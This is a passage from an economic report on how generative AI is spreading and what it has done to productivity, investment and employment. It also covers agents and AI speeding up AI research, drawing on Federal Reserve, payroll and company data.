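| Internet | 7 years to 60% | Hard to separate from the computer's | Part of the same surge |
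| Smartphone | 9 years to 77% of adults | None visible | Labour productivity grew by 1.3% a year |

Among these cases, the technologies that spread faster did not raise productivity more. But there are too few cases to conclude that slow adoption is better, and some of the figures cover only manufacturing while others cover the whole economy. The computer and the internet spread faster than electricity, and the computer's productivity gain came sooner than electricity's national gain. The smartphone does not fit this pattern of faster adoption bringing earlier gains.

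### When technologies arrive and how much people use them

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri compared the spread of 25 technologies across countries over two centuries. They separated when a technology arrived in each country from how intensively people there used it, since both affect the adoption curve. A later arrival makes the curve start later, while less intensive use keeps it lower even after allowing for the late start.

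Poor countries have been getting new technologies sooner and sooner after rich ones, but the gap in how intensively they use them has widened. In an earlier version of the paper, Comin and Mestieri estimated that the two trends together explain about 80 percent of the divergence in income between rich and poor countries since 1820. Late arrival mattered most in the nineteenth century and low intensity of use in the twentieth. Causation probably runs both ways, since rich countries can afford to use more of everything. Even so, a country could have adopted tractors or telephones not long after rich countries did and still have fallen further behind in income.

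The same split is likely to matter for AI, because chatbots arrived almost everywhere at once. Appel and colleagues divided each country's share of the use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country that uses Claude in proportion to that population scores 1. Israel scored 7 and Singapore 4.6, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. These figures cover only one company's product, and they don't separate the number of users from how much each person uses it. But differences this large show that a chatbot's availability in a country is a poor guide to how much people there use it.

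Wealth explains only part of the variation in AI use, which also differs among rich countries. Deming and colleagues found large gaps between Europe and the United States and among European countries. Differences in workers' characteristics and types of firms explained an important part of these gaps. AI use was also closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage workers to use it.

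### Will the lag be shorter for AI?

If AI followed the computer's timetable exactly, counting from ChatGPT's launch, productivity growth would pick up in about 2036. If it followed the timetable of American factories near dams, the gains would come by the early 2030s.

The best reason to expect a short lag is that the infrastructure AI needs is already in place. American factories had to wait for power stations and transmission lines, and the recent studies suggest that this wait was a large part of the delay. Nearly every office in a rich country already has computers and an internet connection, so few firms there face a similar wait. Firms can also get improved models without installing new equipment, whereas a factory with group drive had to replace it to get the benefits of unit drive. Epoch AI found that paying customers of Anthropic's models on OpenRouter, a service that connects software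 to many companies' models, moved almost entirely to the newest version within two months.

However, the factories near the dams still took years to reorganize, and the economic gains depended on that. Narayanan and Kapoor add that earlier waves of software have already taken many of the available gains. In their experience, the step that AI speeds up is seldom the bottleneck, and bottlenecks often involve regulation or other outside constraints. They cite air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, as an example of how long such problems can last.

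Falling prices are a weaker argument. Electricity was expensive for most factories at first, and cheaper electricity sped up adoption after 1914. The price of AI services has also fallen steeply, but basic AI has been cheap or free from the beginning, so price has held back fewer potential users. Appel and colleagues found that businesses connecting their own software to Claude were not very sensitive to price, and that the tasks they used it for most tended to cost more than the rare ones. These businesses had already decided to pay, so the finding can't show how many others would join at a lower price. Lower prices probably matter most for automated systems that run all day, whose computing bills can become large.

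AI may speed up its own adoption. With earlier technologies, skilled people had to work out what the technology was good for, and firms that lacked such people waited. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with the observation that AI could take over part of this role. People had to redesign factories around the electric motor, but an AI agent might be able to do some of the equivalent work, such as cleaning up a company's records, connecting its databases and writing the new procedures. That would shorten the stage of adoption that took longest in the past.

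In 2025 people were still doing most of this work. OpenAI was sending engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly to farmers, to set up services like personalized advice on spraying pesticides. Appel and colleagues also found that complex uses depended on giving the model the right information about the business, which for some firms would first require expensive work on their data and organization. Agents have improved a great deal since then and can probably do more of the technical part. They are less likely to speed up decisions about who loses a job, who answers for a mistake and which department gives up control of its data, because these need agreement from people who may not want the change.

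## Productivity, investment and employment data so far

If AI followed the fastest historical precedent, national statistics for 2026 could already show a small effect. Economists disagree about whether they do, and mostly debate American data because American firms lead in adopting AI.

### The Federal Reserve staff assessment

The broadest recent review is *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), by Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve. They published it in November but had finished most of the analysis in June. They found a surge in investment, higher prices for some goods, small and mixed effects on jobs, and a small effect on productivity growth.

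Companies planned more than $1 trillion of new American data centres in 2025, up from nearly $300 billion the year before, according to 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news summary of a Federal Reserve paper. The Fed economists expect spending on data centres to reach an annual rate of more than $880 billion by the end of 2027, or over 2 percent of GDP, based on projects announced by May 2026. Delays are likely, since buyers of some gas turbines now wait more than five years, up from two.

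This demand has made memory chips, storage devices and circuit boards more expensive. Consumer prices for a category that includes video, audio and computing equipment rose by almost 8 percent in the year to March 2026, after falling by about 3 percent a year for three years. Carollo and colleagues judge that the effect on overall inflation is noticeable but limited. If AI were making firms much more efficient, lower costs should eventually bring prices down, but the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) found no sign of that yet.

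Carollo and colleagues agree that American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but they don't credit AI because most of the rise came before generative AI had spread. In an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization in Washington, Syverson writes that output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s, jumped and fell back during the pandemic, and has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and took much longer to become common at work.

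Syverson also suggests that the acceleration may have started because Americans began changing jobs and founding businesses at higher rates during the pandemic. When people move from badly run firms to better ones, output per hour rises without any new technology.

Survey estimates also suggest that the rise in time savings would have added only about 0.3 percentage points to growth in the year to spring 2026, even if workers had turned every saved hour into output. The acceleration since mid-2022 is about 0.7 points a year, so chatbots and similar tools probably account for less than half of it, and possibly very little.

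The timing argument is good evidence about how the acceleration began but weaker evidence about why it has lasted. A burst of job changes in 2021 should matter less each year, while AI use has grown. Syverson therefore thinks AI becomes a more plausible cause as the faster growth continues.

### The latest productivity figures

The latest official figures, published on 8 December in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), show that output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Output rose at the same rate and hours worked did not change.

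| Period | Growth in output per hour, annual rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Since mid-2022 | About 2.2% | Syverson |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone | 4.9% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

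An annual rate of 4.9 percent means productivity rose by about 1.2 percent within the quarter, half of the growth for the whole year. In the previous three quarters, it grew at an annual rate of only about 1.6 percent, close to the slow pace of the 2010s. A forecaster would have concluded from the first three quarters that the acceleration was over, and from the last quarter alone that a boom had begun.

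A month earlier, the bureau had estimated third-quarter productivity growth at 3.6 percent. It raised the estimate by 1.3 points because new data showed more output. That revision is several times larger than any effect most economists attribute to AI over a year, so growth in a single quarter is almost no evidence of AI's impact. American productivity growth over several years is more informative, and it has gone from unusually slow to about average for the period since 1947.

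### The case that AI is already visible

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, argued in a February 2026 Financial Times article, "The AI productivity take-off is finally visible," that AI had begun to raise national productivity. Fortune (2026) reported his argument and contrasted it with the view of Torsten Slok of Apollo, who said AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data."

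Marginal Revolution's *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics* (2026) quotes Brynjolfsson's main evidence. Revised figures lowered the estimate of 2025 job growth by about 403,000, but the economy kept growing strongly, at 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter by the figure he used. Since fewer people produced this output than first reported, each must have produced more. He estimated that productivity rose about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the earlier average of 1.4 percent.

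Brynjolfsson was right about the direction of the revision. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its figures for hours worked in every quarter from spring 2024 to autumn 2025 and left output unchanged. That raised estimated productivity growth since the end of 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year. But 403,000 jobs is about a quarter of one percent of American payroll employment, so the revision can explain only about a quarter of a percentage point of the extra growth in 2025. It doesn't show why firms hired fewer people, since employers also hire less when immigration falls or when they expect a recession.

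His other figures depend on how growth is measured. Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*, which reprints the official release, reports growth of 2.8 percent from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025, slightly more than Brynjolfsson's estimate. It also reports growth of 2.2 percent from the 2024 annual average to the 2025 annual average. Both figures are correct, but the first puts more weight on late 2025, which is appropriate if AI had just begun to affect productivity but not if those quarters were a fluke.

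Fourth-quarter GDP growth is now 0.2 percent instead of 3.7 percent, according to a chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). This weakens Brynjolfsson's argument less than it might seem, because the productivity statistics exclude the government. Output in the businesses they cover grew at a rate of 2.6 percent, according to the first official estimate.

The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* lists further objections: the data are noisy, nobody has established that AI caused the gains, and growth may have come from building data centres. It also notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm. *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), from his own Stanford Digital Economy Lab, is more cautious. It reports no break from recent levels in total factor productivity growth, although it tests for signs of explosive growth,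 a much higher bar than the one in his article.

### Which industries accelerated

If AI caused the acceleration, productivity should have risen most in the industries that use AI most. Comparing industries might therefore separate AI's effect from that of a general recovery in the same years, which timing alone can't do.

Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, sorted American industries into three groups by how much AI could affect their work. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which consists of information, finance, and professional and business services. But the three groups' trends have stayed fairly steady, so productivity in the most exposed group was already growing faster before chatbots arrived. A widening gap in growth rates would be better evidence of AI's effect than a constant one.

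Syverson compared the growth each industry contributed in 2019–25 with what it contributed in 2007–19, and plotted the change against the industry's rate of AI adoption. Industries that used AI more accelerated more on average, but the link was weak enough to be chance. Much of that weakness came from retail, which accelerated a lot while using little AI. Without retail, the link is more than twice as strong and much less likely to be chance. Syverson warns that dropping an inconvenient industry is "thin statistical ice," and he is right, since with so few industries, choosing which ones to leave out can produce almost any result.

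*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City bulletin, found that a small set of industries accounted for most of the productivity gains since late 2022. Productivity grew faster in industries that used more AI, but AI adoption explained little of the national acceleration.

The most favourable evidence for Brynjolfsson's side comes from the information industry, which includes software publishers, film studios and telephone companies. Since generative AI appeared, productivity there has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). Programmers were early and heavy users of AI, so one would expect productivity gains to appear in this industry first. But it employs only about 2 percent of American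 workers. Under the industry weighting Syverson uses, even an extra five points of annual productivity growth there would add only about 0.1 points to national growth.

The national accounts have no separate entry for AI, so its effect has to be estimated indirectly. Highfill and Samuels (2026) attempted this with industry data in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*. In their baseline model, AI raised productivity and reduced the inputs firms needed. That supports the view that AI is already having an economic effect, though they present the result as an early estimate and spend much of the paper on measurement problems.

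The industry evidence is compatible with a small contribution from AI in a few places, but it doesn't support the claim that AI has caused most of the national acceleration in productivity. Manufacturing, which used AI in factories before chatbots existed, had slightly lower output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

### Why AI spending raises GDP

Statisticians calculate GDP by adding up spending by consumers, businesses and the government, then adding exports and subtracting imports. They subtract imports because the other categories include goods made abroad.

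Suppose a cloud computing company spends $90 million on a small data centre. Two thirds goes on servers from Taiwan and one third on a building that local firms put up. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates roughly this split between computing equipment and everything else for a typical AI campus. Business investment rises by $90 million and imports by $60 million, so GDP rises by $30 million, even if nobody ever switches the servers on.

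Building a data centre doesn't necessarily raise labour productivity, because it adds to hours worked as well as to GDP. If the builders' output per hour is about average for the economy, productivity stays the same. Gains from using AI come later, when a law firm or hospital produces more with the same staff because of it. The data centre's owner will also sell computing services with few employees, which raises labour productivity but not necessarily total factor productivity.

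Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, has used the Federal Reserve staff's forecasting model to estimate the effect of the AI building boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and on computing and communications equipment exceeded its 2015–22 trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Furman assumes that 75 percent of this extra spending went on imports, which leaves about 0.3 percent of GDP for American producers. His simulation also shows GDP rising by about 0.3 percent.

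The import share of AI investment is uncertain. Carollo and colleagues put it at about half, which would leave American producers with about 0.65 percent of GDP before allowing for other effects. Furman's estimate of 75 percent is an average of about 90 percent for computers, 80 percent for communications equipment and 10 percent for construction, and he thinks the true share could be higher. By either estimate, about half or more of the spending goes abroad and adds nothing to American GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh cites projections that the capital spending of five large technology companies alone will exceed $800 billion in 2026, up from about $97 billion in 2020.

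Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that business investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter, but that a surge in imports of chips and other AI goods held back growth. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) concluded that AI's net contribution was therefore smaller than its contribution through investment. Soto and colleagues built a trade-adjusted measure from software, data centres, power facilities and computers. It shows a meaningful contribution to growth from early 2025 to early 2026, but the size varies a lot from quarter to quarter because of imports.

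AI also raises spending through the stock market. Seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's launch, and people who own shares spend more when they feel richer. Furman estimates that the building boom and the rise in share prices together have raised GDP by about 0.6 percent. Some AI investment has displaced other investment. Private investment excluding data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, attributes part of the fall to competition for construction workers.

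Furman's estimate also weakens the objection that building data centres explains the recent productivity figures. An extra 0.6 percent of GDP since mid-2024 is less than 0.3 points a year, and some of it came from more people working, which raises hours as well as output. The boom also started two years after productivity began to accelerate. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity a little, though he says you have to "squint" to see it.

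### What firms report about headcount

The employment data are more direct, because the Census Bureau has asked firms how AI affected their number of workers. Tabarrok compared responses from the 2025–26 survey with those from two years earlier, when the bureau first asked. The share reporting no change rose from 94.6 to 95.7 percent, while the share reporting an increase fell from 2.8 to 2.3 percent and the share reporting a decrease fell from 2.6 to 2.0 percent. Far more firms used AI by the second survey, but a smaller share reported any effect on employment. Weighting firms by their number of workers gives nearly the same result.

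Among firms where AI replaced any tasks, the share reporting that it had taken over a large number rose from 2.4 to 7.1 percent, and the share reporting a moderate number rose from 13 to 22 percent. These firms are only about a tenth of AI adopters, so the change is easy to miss in figures for all adopters.

Answers to the headcount question are good evidence against mass layoffs caused by AI, but much weaker evidence about hiring. A firm that cuts one job counts the same as a firm that cuts a thousand. A manager who leaves two junior posts empty may not think of that as AI changing the firm's employment, particularly if other departments grew. Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that AI affects younger workers through slower hiring rather than layoffs, which the question is likely to miss.

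### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of an effect on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study published in August 2025 by a team led by Brynjolfsson. It used payroll data from ADP, the largest payroll software company in the United States (Lichtenberg, 2026). The title compares young workers to the birds that miners used to detect gas.

Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen sorted occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with, then tracked employment by age. According to 金融界's summary, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 16 percent relative to older workers in the same jobs and to workers in less exposed ones. Software developers and customer service workers were among those affected. One likely reason is that beginners do more of the simple, standardized tasks, while experienced staff have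 knowledge of the firm that isn't in any model's training data.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates the figures monthly. The 2026 sample follows 25,000 firms over the five years to April 2026. These firms employed 4.6 million workers with a known occupation when ChatGPT came out.

| Annual growth in employment since November 2022 | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
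| Workers aged 22 to 25 | −3.8% | +2.0% |
| Workers of all ages | +1.1% | +2.0% |

Over almost three and a half years, the rates for young workers compound to a gap of about 18 percent. The declines have deepened since the original study, and the laboratory sees faint signs of the same pattern in workers up to age 34. The declines for young workers were mainly in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, and the laboratory found no clear link with employment in occupations where people mostly work together with it. If that holds up, the number of workers using AI in an occupation is a poor guide to what will happen to jobs there.

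A decline this sharp can still have almost no effect on national employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in the sample, and the most exposed fifth of occupations accounted for 38.3 percent. If young workers had the same mix of jobs as everyone else, those in the most exposed fifth held a little under 3 percent of all jobs. A 12 percent fall in that group, which is what the annual rate adds up to, would reduce the sample's total employment by about a third of one percent.

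### Objections to the payroll evidence

The sample includes only ADP customers that stayed in the data for all five years, so it does not represent the whole American labour market. This restriction prevents firms that join or leave from distorting the trend, but it also excludes every company founded since 2021. If new firms hire young programmers whom old firms no longer want, the study would count the jobs lost at the old firms but not those hires.

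Researchers also disagree about whether AI caused the fall. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped when interest rates rose, and many of the exposed jobs can also be done from home. The original researchers say the pattern remains after they control for interest rates and remote work, and when they leave out the technology industry. In a 2026 paper that the laboratory cites, Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler also find that young people's share of hiring has fallen in exposed jobs, but they attribute this to remote work. A 2026 paper by Tucker suggests that some of the decline may have begun before ChatGPT.

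Humlum and Vestergaard found the same difference between young and older workers in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a worker's employer encouraged the use of AI. If AI were the cause, firms that encourage its use should have cut back more on young workers than other firms did. An American study by Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger did find that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't. The two results could both be true if American firms use AI more aggressively, or if the American adopters had hired too many juniors beforehand. Encouragement is also an imperfect measure of AI use, because many people use chatbots at firms that never mention them.

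Studies of total employment mostly find little or no effect from AI. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found little relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and changes in employment, and a follow-up that allowed for other differences between occupations found the same. Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis found, in data through 2024, that exposed industries had added jobs. Highfill and Samuels found a shift towards younger and less educated workers in industries that use more AI, the opposite of what the payroll study suggests.

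The fall in young people's employment in exposed jobs is probably real, since it appears in very different data from two countries. It is unclear how much of the fall AI caused, and the Danish result is the strongest reason to doubt AI's role. Even if AI caused all of it, the fall is too small to have raised national productivity much by removing workers.

### What small effects rule out

The aggregate data do rule out some large claims about AI's effect. American productivity has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022. If AI had been adding two points of that, output per hour would have nearly stopped growing without it. A more believable upper limit is the whole 0.7-point acceleration in productivity growth, but crediting AI with all of it ignores that the acceleration started before AI use became widespread. The growth that the definition of transformative AI requires has not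 begun.

AI could be adding 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, but nobody could detect that in these statistics, because official revisions to hours changed the growth rate for a six-year period by 0.2 points. The Fed economists' conclusion that effects are small is therefore closer to Brynjolfsson's claim that they have begun than the headlines suggest. They disagree mainly about how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

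The dip of the productivity J-curve could also be masking gains. Syverson, Brynjolfsson and Rock found that the dip could last well over a decade with earlier technologies. The same could well be true of AI, but only if firms are making complementary investments. Among firms using AI in the Census survey, 64 percent said they had changed nothing about the business to use it, 15 percent had trained existing staff, and 15 percent had built new workflows. The uncounted investment is probably substantial at some large companies and close to zero at most adopters, so it can't mask a large national gain from AI today.

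Output is hard to measure in services because statisticians often infer it by dividing a firm's revenue by a price index. Suppose an accounting firm uses AI to prepare twice as many tax returns and halves its fee, so its revenue is unchanged. Measured output doubles if the price index reflects the cut, but otherwise it stays the same. Soto and colleagues add that gains may be recorded in the wrong industry, since many firms buy AI as an input to something else they produce. These measurement problems probably hide some of AI's effect, although similar problems existed in the 1990s and the computer boom was still visible in the data.

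The Fed paper is also limited because most of its analysis was finished by June 2026, before the strong third quarter and later improvements in AI agents. The paper expects AI's effects on productivity to eventually be large and persistent, and says productivity growth may rise further over the next several years as firms learn to use the tools.

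## Large economic effects from few users

AI has had a small effect on national statistics so far, but it could still have a large one later, and that effect need not come from the billion people who use chatbots. A few organizations can change an economy if everyone else buys what they make. The software industry has already done this to some extent. Bontadini and colleagues report that software-producing industries make up only about 6 percent of the American economy outside farming but contributed more than 40 percent of its recent acceleration in total factor productivity growth.

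A user count does not show how much each person does with AI, and it leaves out software that calls a language model without any person involved, such as a program that sorts a company's invoices.

### From chat to agents

A chatbot stops after each answer, so the amount of work it does depends on how long a person spends using it. An agent can keep working for hours while the person does something else.

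The best evidence on this shift comes from OpenAI's records of Codex, its agent for programming and office work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared Codex with ChatGPT over the four weeks to 11 June 2026. The researchers all worked for OpenAI, some as paid contractors.

| Account type | Share of active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
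| Individual plans | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organizations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

On individual plans, the average Codex user generated at least 20 times as many tokens with Codex as the average user did with ChatGPT. In organizations, it was eight to ten times as many.

Averages for a whole profession hide this too. The average engineer on an organizational account produced 27 percent of their tokens with Codex, because most engineers used it little or not at all. But Codex produced 88 percent of all the tokens engineers generated.

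Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in early June, over six times as many as in February, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026). ChatGPT had more than 900 million. Even if all the new Codex users had been new to OpenAI, they would have increased its weekly users by only about half a percent, and most had probably used ChatGPT already, so they didn't add to the total.

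Spending is similarly uneven. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that people who use Anthropic's business product for work other than coding cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, while 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000, presumably per year. At $100,000 a year, one customer spends as much as about 111 people at $75 a month.

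### One person, many agents

The work that people hand to agents is roughly a product:

*work delegated = users × agents per user × hours per agent × useful work per hour*

A user count measures only the first factor, and the other three can grow even if the number of users doesn't. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours in total. Employees at the 99th percentile recently ran about 71 hours of agent work a day, 28 times the median. The daily total can exceed 24 hours because several agents work at once.

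Few people outside OpenAI work like this yet. About two thirds of Codex users never ran two agents at once in the week that Johnston and colleagues studied, while 29 percent of OpenAI's staff ran five or more. The staff have no usage limits and the company trains them to use agents, so they are a poor guide to ordinary offices today. But people elsewhere are delegating larger jobs. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual Codex users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2 to 26 percent, according to an AI classifier's estimates.

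Tokens and running time measure how much work agents do, but they are weak evidence of its value. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes an engineer who supervised Claude while it made more than 800 fixes in a month, cutting one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic adds that nobody would otherwise have done this kind of work, so it was probably worth much less than four years of an engineer's salary.

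Johnston and colleagues conclude that counts of users, chats and messages "may become less informative" as agents spread. They suggest tracking the difficulty of delegated tasks, how long agents run, and what they produce.

### How AI speeds up research on AI

AI companies are among the heaviest users of agents, and their use could matter far more than their size suggests, because a better model can help build the next one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on Anthropic's filing for its share sale, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's plan to "close the loop" in this way as the core of its business.

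AI researchers decide what to try, design an experiment, write the code, run it on many chips, analyse the results and tell their colleagues. Agents now do much of the coding, run and monitor experiments, and diagnose crashes. If researchers can test more ideas each month, they find more improvements, such as a training method that produces a better model on the same chips. The improved model then does more of the work in the next round.

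OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, agents in the company's research organization worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work. Until June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the people. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At that rate, one researcher would use $35,000 of computing in less than three months. The median American firm in one survey planned to spend that much on AI in all of 2026.

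In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code run four times as fast. Anthropic's best model averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and a newer one reached 52-fold in April 2026. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training runs would not become 52 times faster.

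Agents have also done a whole research project. Anthropic asked them how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Scores were expected to fall between the weak model's own and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 percent of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using $18,000 of computing. If the researchers worked ordinary weeks, they spent about 80 hours between them, so the agents made less progress per hour but could work ten times as many hours. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

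### Compute, experiments and judgement

Ideas have to be tested, and large tests need a lot of chips. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing that researchers used to train them fell by 59 percent in a week. Work on other models used about 85 percent of the freed computing. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for chips, so writing code faster would have lengthened the queue. The number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing capacity had also grown, so agents don't explain the whole increase.

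Checking work is another limit. People at Anthropic now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, so an automated reviewer now checks it before the human reviewers do. Anthropic compares the problem to Amdahl's law, the computing version of the weak-links argument.

Agents are weakest at choosing what to do. Planning makes up a tiny share of the text they produce for OpenAI's researchers, and people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. To test judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had made a wrong turn and had models suggest the next step. Another model, which could see how the session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. But when Anthropic used moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated higher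 only about 20 percent of the time. Because all 129 moments in the first test were human mistakes, the 64 percent figure is weak evidence that models choose better than researchers in general.

Anthropic argues that weak judgement may not hold back progress much, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That is plausible for small improvements but less convincing for choosing which large training runs to fund, since a company can afford only a few.

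### How much of Anthropic's work Claude does

Anthropic has published more numbers about this than its rivals, but the numbers measure different things. The June figures come from *When AI builds itself*. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) reports later ones from the share-sale filing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimates Claude's share of research work.

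| Measure | Result | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% | May 2026 | Lines that Anthropic could trace to Claude |
| Code contributions that Claude wrote | Over 90% | September 2026 | Share-sale filing |
| Code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times | Second quarter of 2026 | Merged lines |
| Code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | Over 45 times | Third quarter of 2026 | Share-sale filing |
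| Research and development work that Claude led | 26%, up from under 1% in February | August 2026 | Ratings by Anthropic's own models, of work under human supervision |
| Researchers' output with AI, compared with no AI | 4 times | March 2026 | Median answer in a poll of 130 staff |

The 80 percent figure probably understates how much code people have stopped writing, because Anthropic can't trace every line and other automatic tools write some of the rest. The 26 percent figure is more relevant to the loop, but it depends on how Anthropic's models classify who "led" a piece of work.

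The poll of 130 staff is the weakest evidence. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and said it provided little evidence about the level of risk.

### An outside estimate of the speed-up

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated what eight times as much code means for research. Kwa (2026) notes that some colleagues disagree with the result. The simplest version of the model is:

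*rise in research output per person = (rise in code) ^ (share of time spent coding before AI)*

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, eight times as much code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times as much research. This model assumes that AI doesn't help with the other half of the job, and that each extra line of code adds less than the one before. It also assumes that lines of code are as useful as they used to be. Kwa lowers the estimate to about 2.5 to allow for AI speeding up unimportant code the most.

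The result could be too high if AI writes longer code for the same task. In METR's first trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. Correcting for that reduces the gain to a factor of about two.

Kwa's estimate of the speed-up hardly depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and other research work. When σ is between 0.5 and 2, eight times as much code implies a speed-up of 2.75 to 2.91. The range is this narrow only because the increase happens to be eightfold. For the later figure of 45 times, the same equations give 3.7 to 12. Lines of code are now rising faster than before, but they have become nearly useless for estimating the speed-up.

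Faster researchers don't speed up AI progress by the same amount, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization:

*speed-up of AI progress = (speed-up of researchers)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45*

If researchers become 2.5 times as productive while computing power stays constant, AI progress becomes about 1.7 times as fast. This agrees with Anthropic's statement in August that AI had made the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026).

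Experts disagree widely about how much more productive researchers must become to double the pace of AI progress. Kwa's formula requires them to be 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at about five times and interprets the AI Futures Project's model as implying about eight. Anthropic estimated roughly ten times the gain it observed, or about 40 times. If Anthropic is right, the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development is still weak, but if Kwa is right, it may be only a few model releases from doubling the pace.

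An outside organization with access to the company might settle this, but none has so far. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Progress in the models also doesn't show whether AI is speeding up its own development. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. But the acceleration began around April 2024, when Anthropic's engineers were still writing code at their old pace. Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models and new training methods, so AI's help with its own development is unlikely to have started it.

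### Scientific results and when they raise output

Small teams can also use AI to produce results that matter to people who never use it. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that its researchers, with Claude's help, had worked out the three-dimensional structure of a *vault*, a large hollow protein particle, built in bacteria-like cells. 金融界 describes this as a first. The team also cut the time to purify such particles from about three days to 90 minutes.

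The new purification method could save other laboratories time almost immediately. The structure adds nothing to economic output yet. If somebody eventually uses vaults to carry drugs into cells, the benefit would come after years of design and clinical trials, and patients would not count as AI users.

Results in software can spread faster. Anthropic's Project Glasswing used an advanced model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for security flaws in widely used programs, and found more than ten thousand serious ones within weeks. Fixing a single program can protect millions of people through an ordinary update. But somebody has to write, test and install each fix, and Anthropic says this is now the bottleneck, rather than finding the flaws. The main benefit, break-ins that never happen, is also hard to see in GDP.

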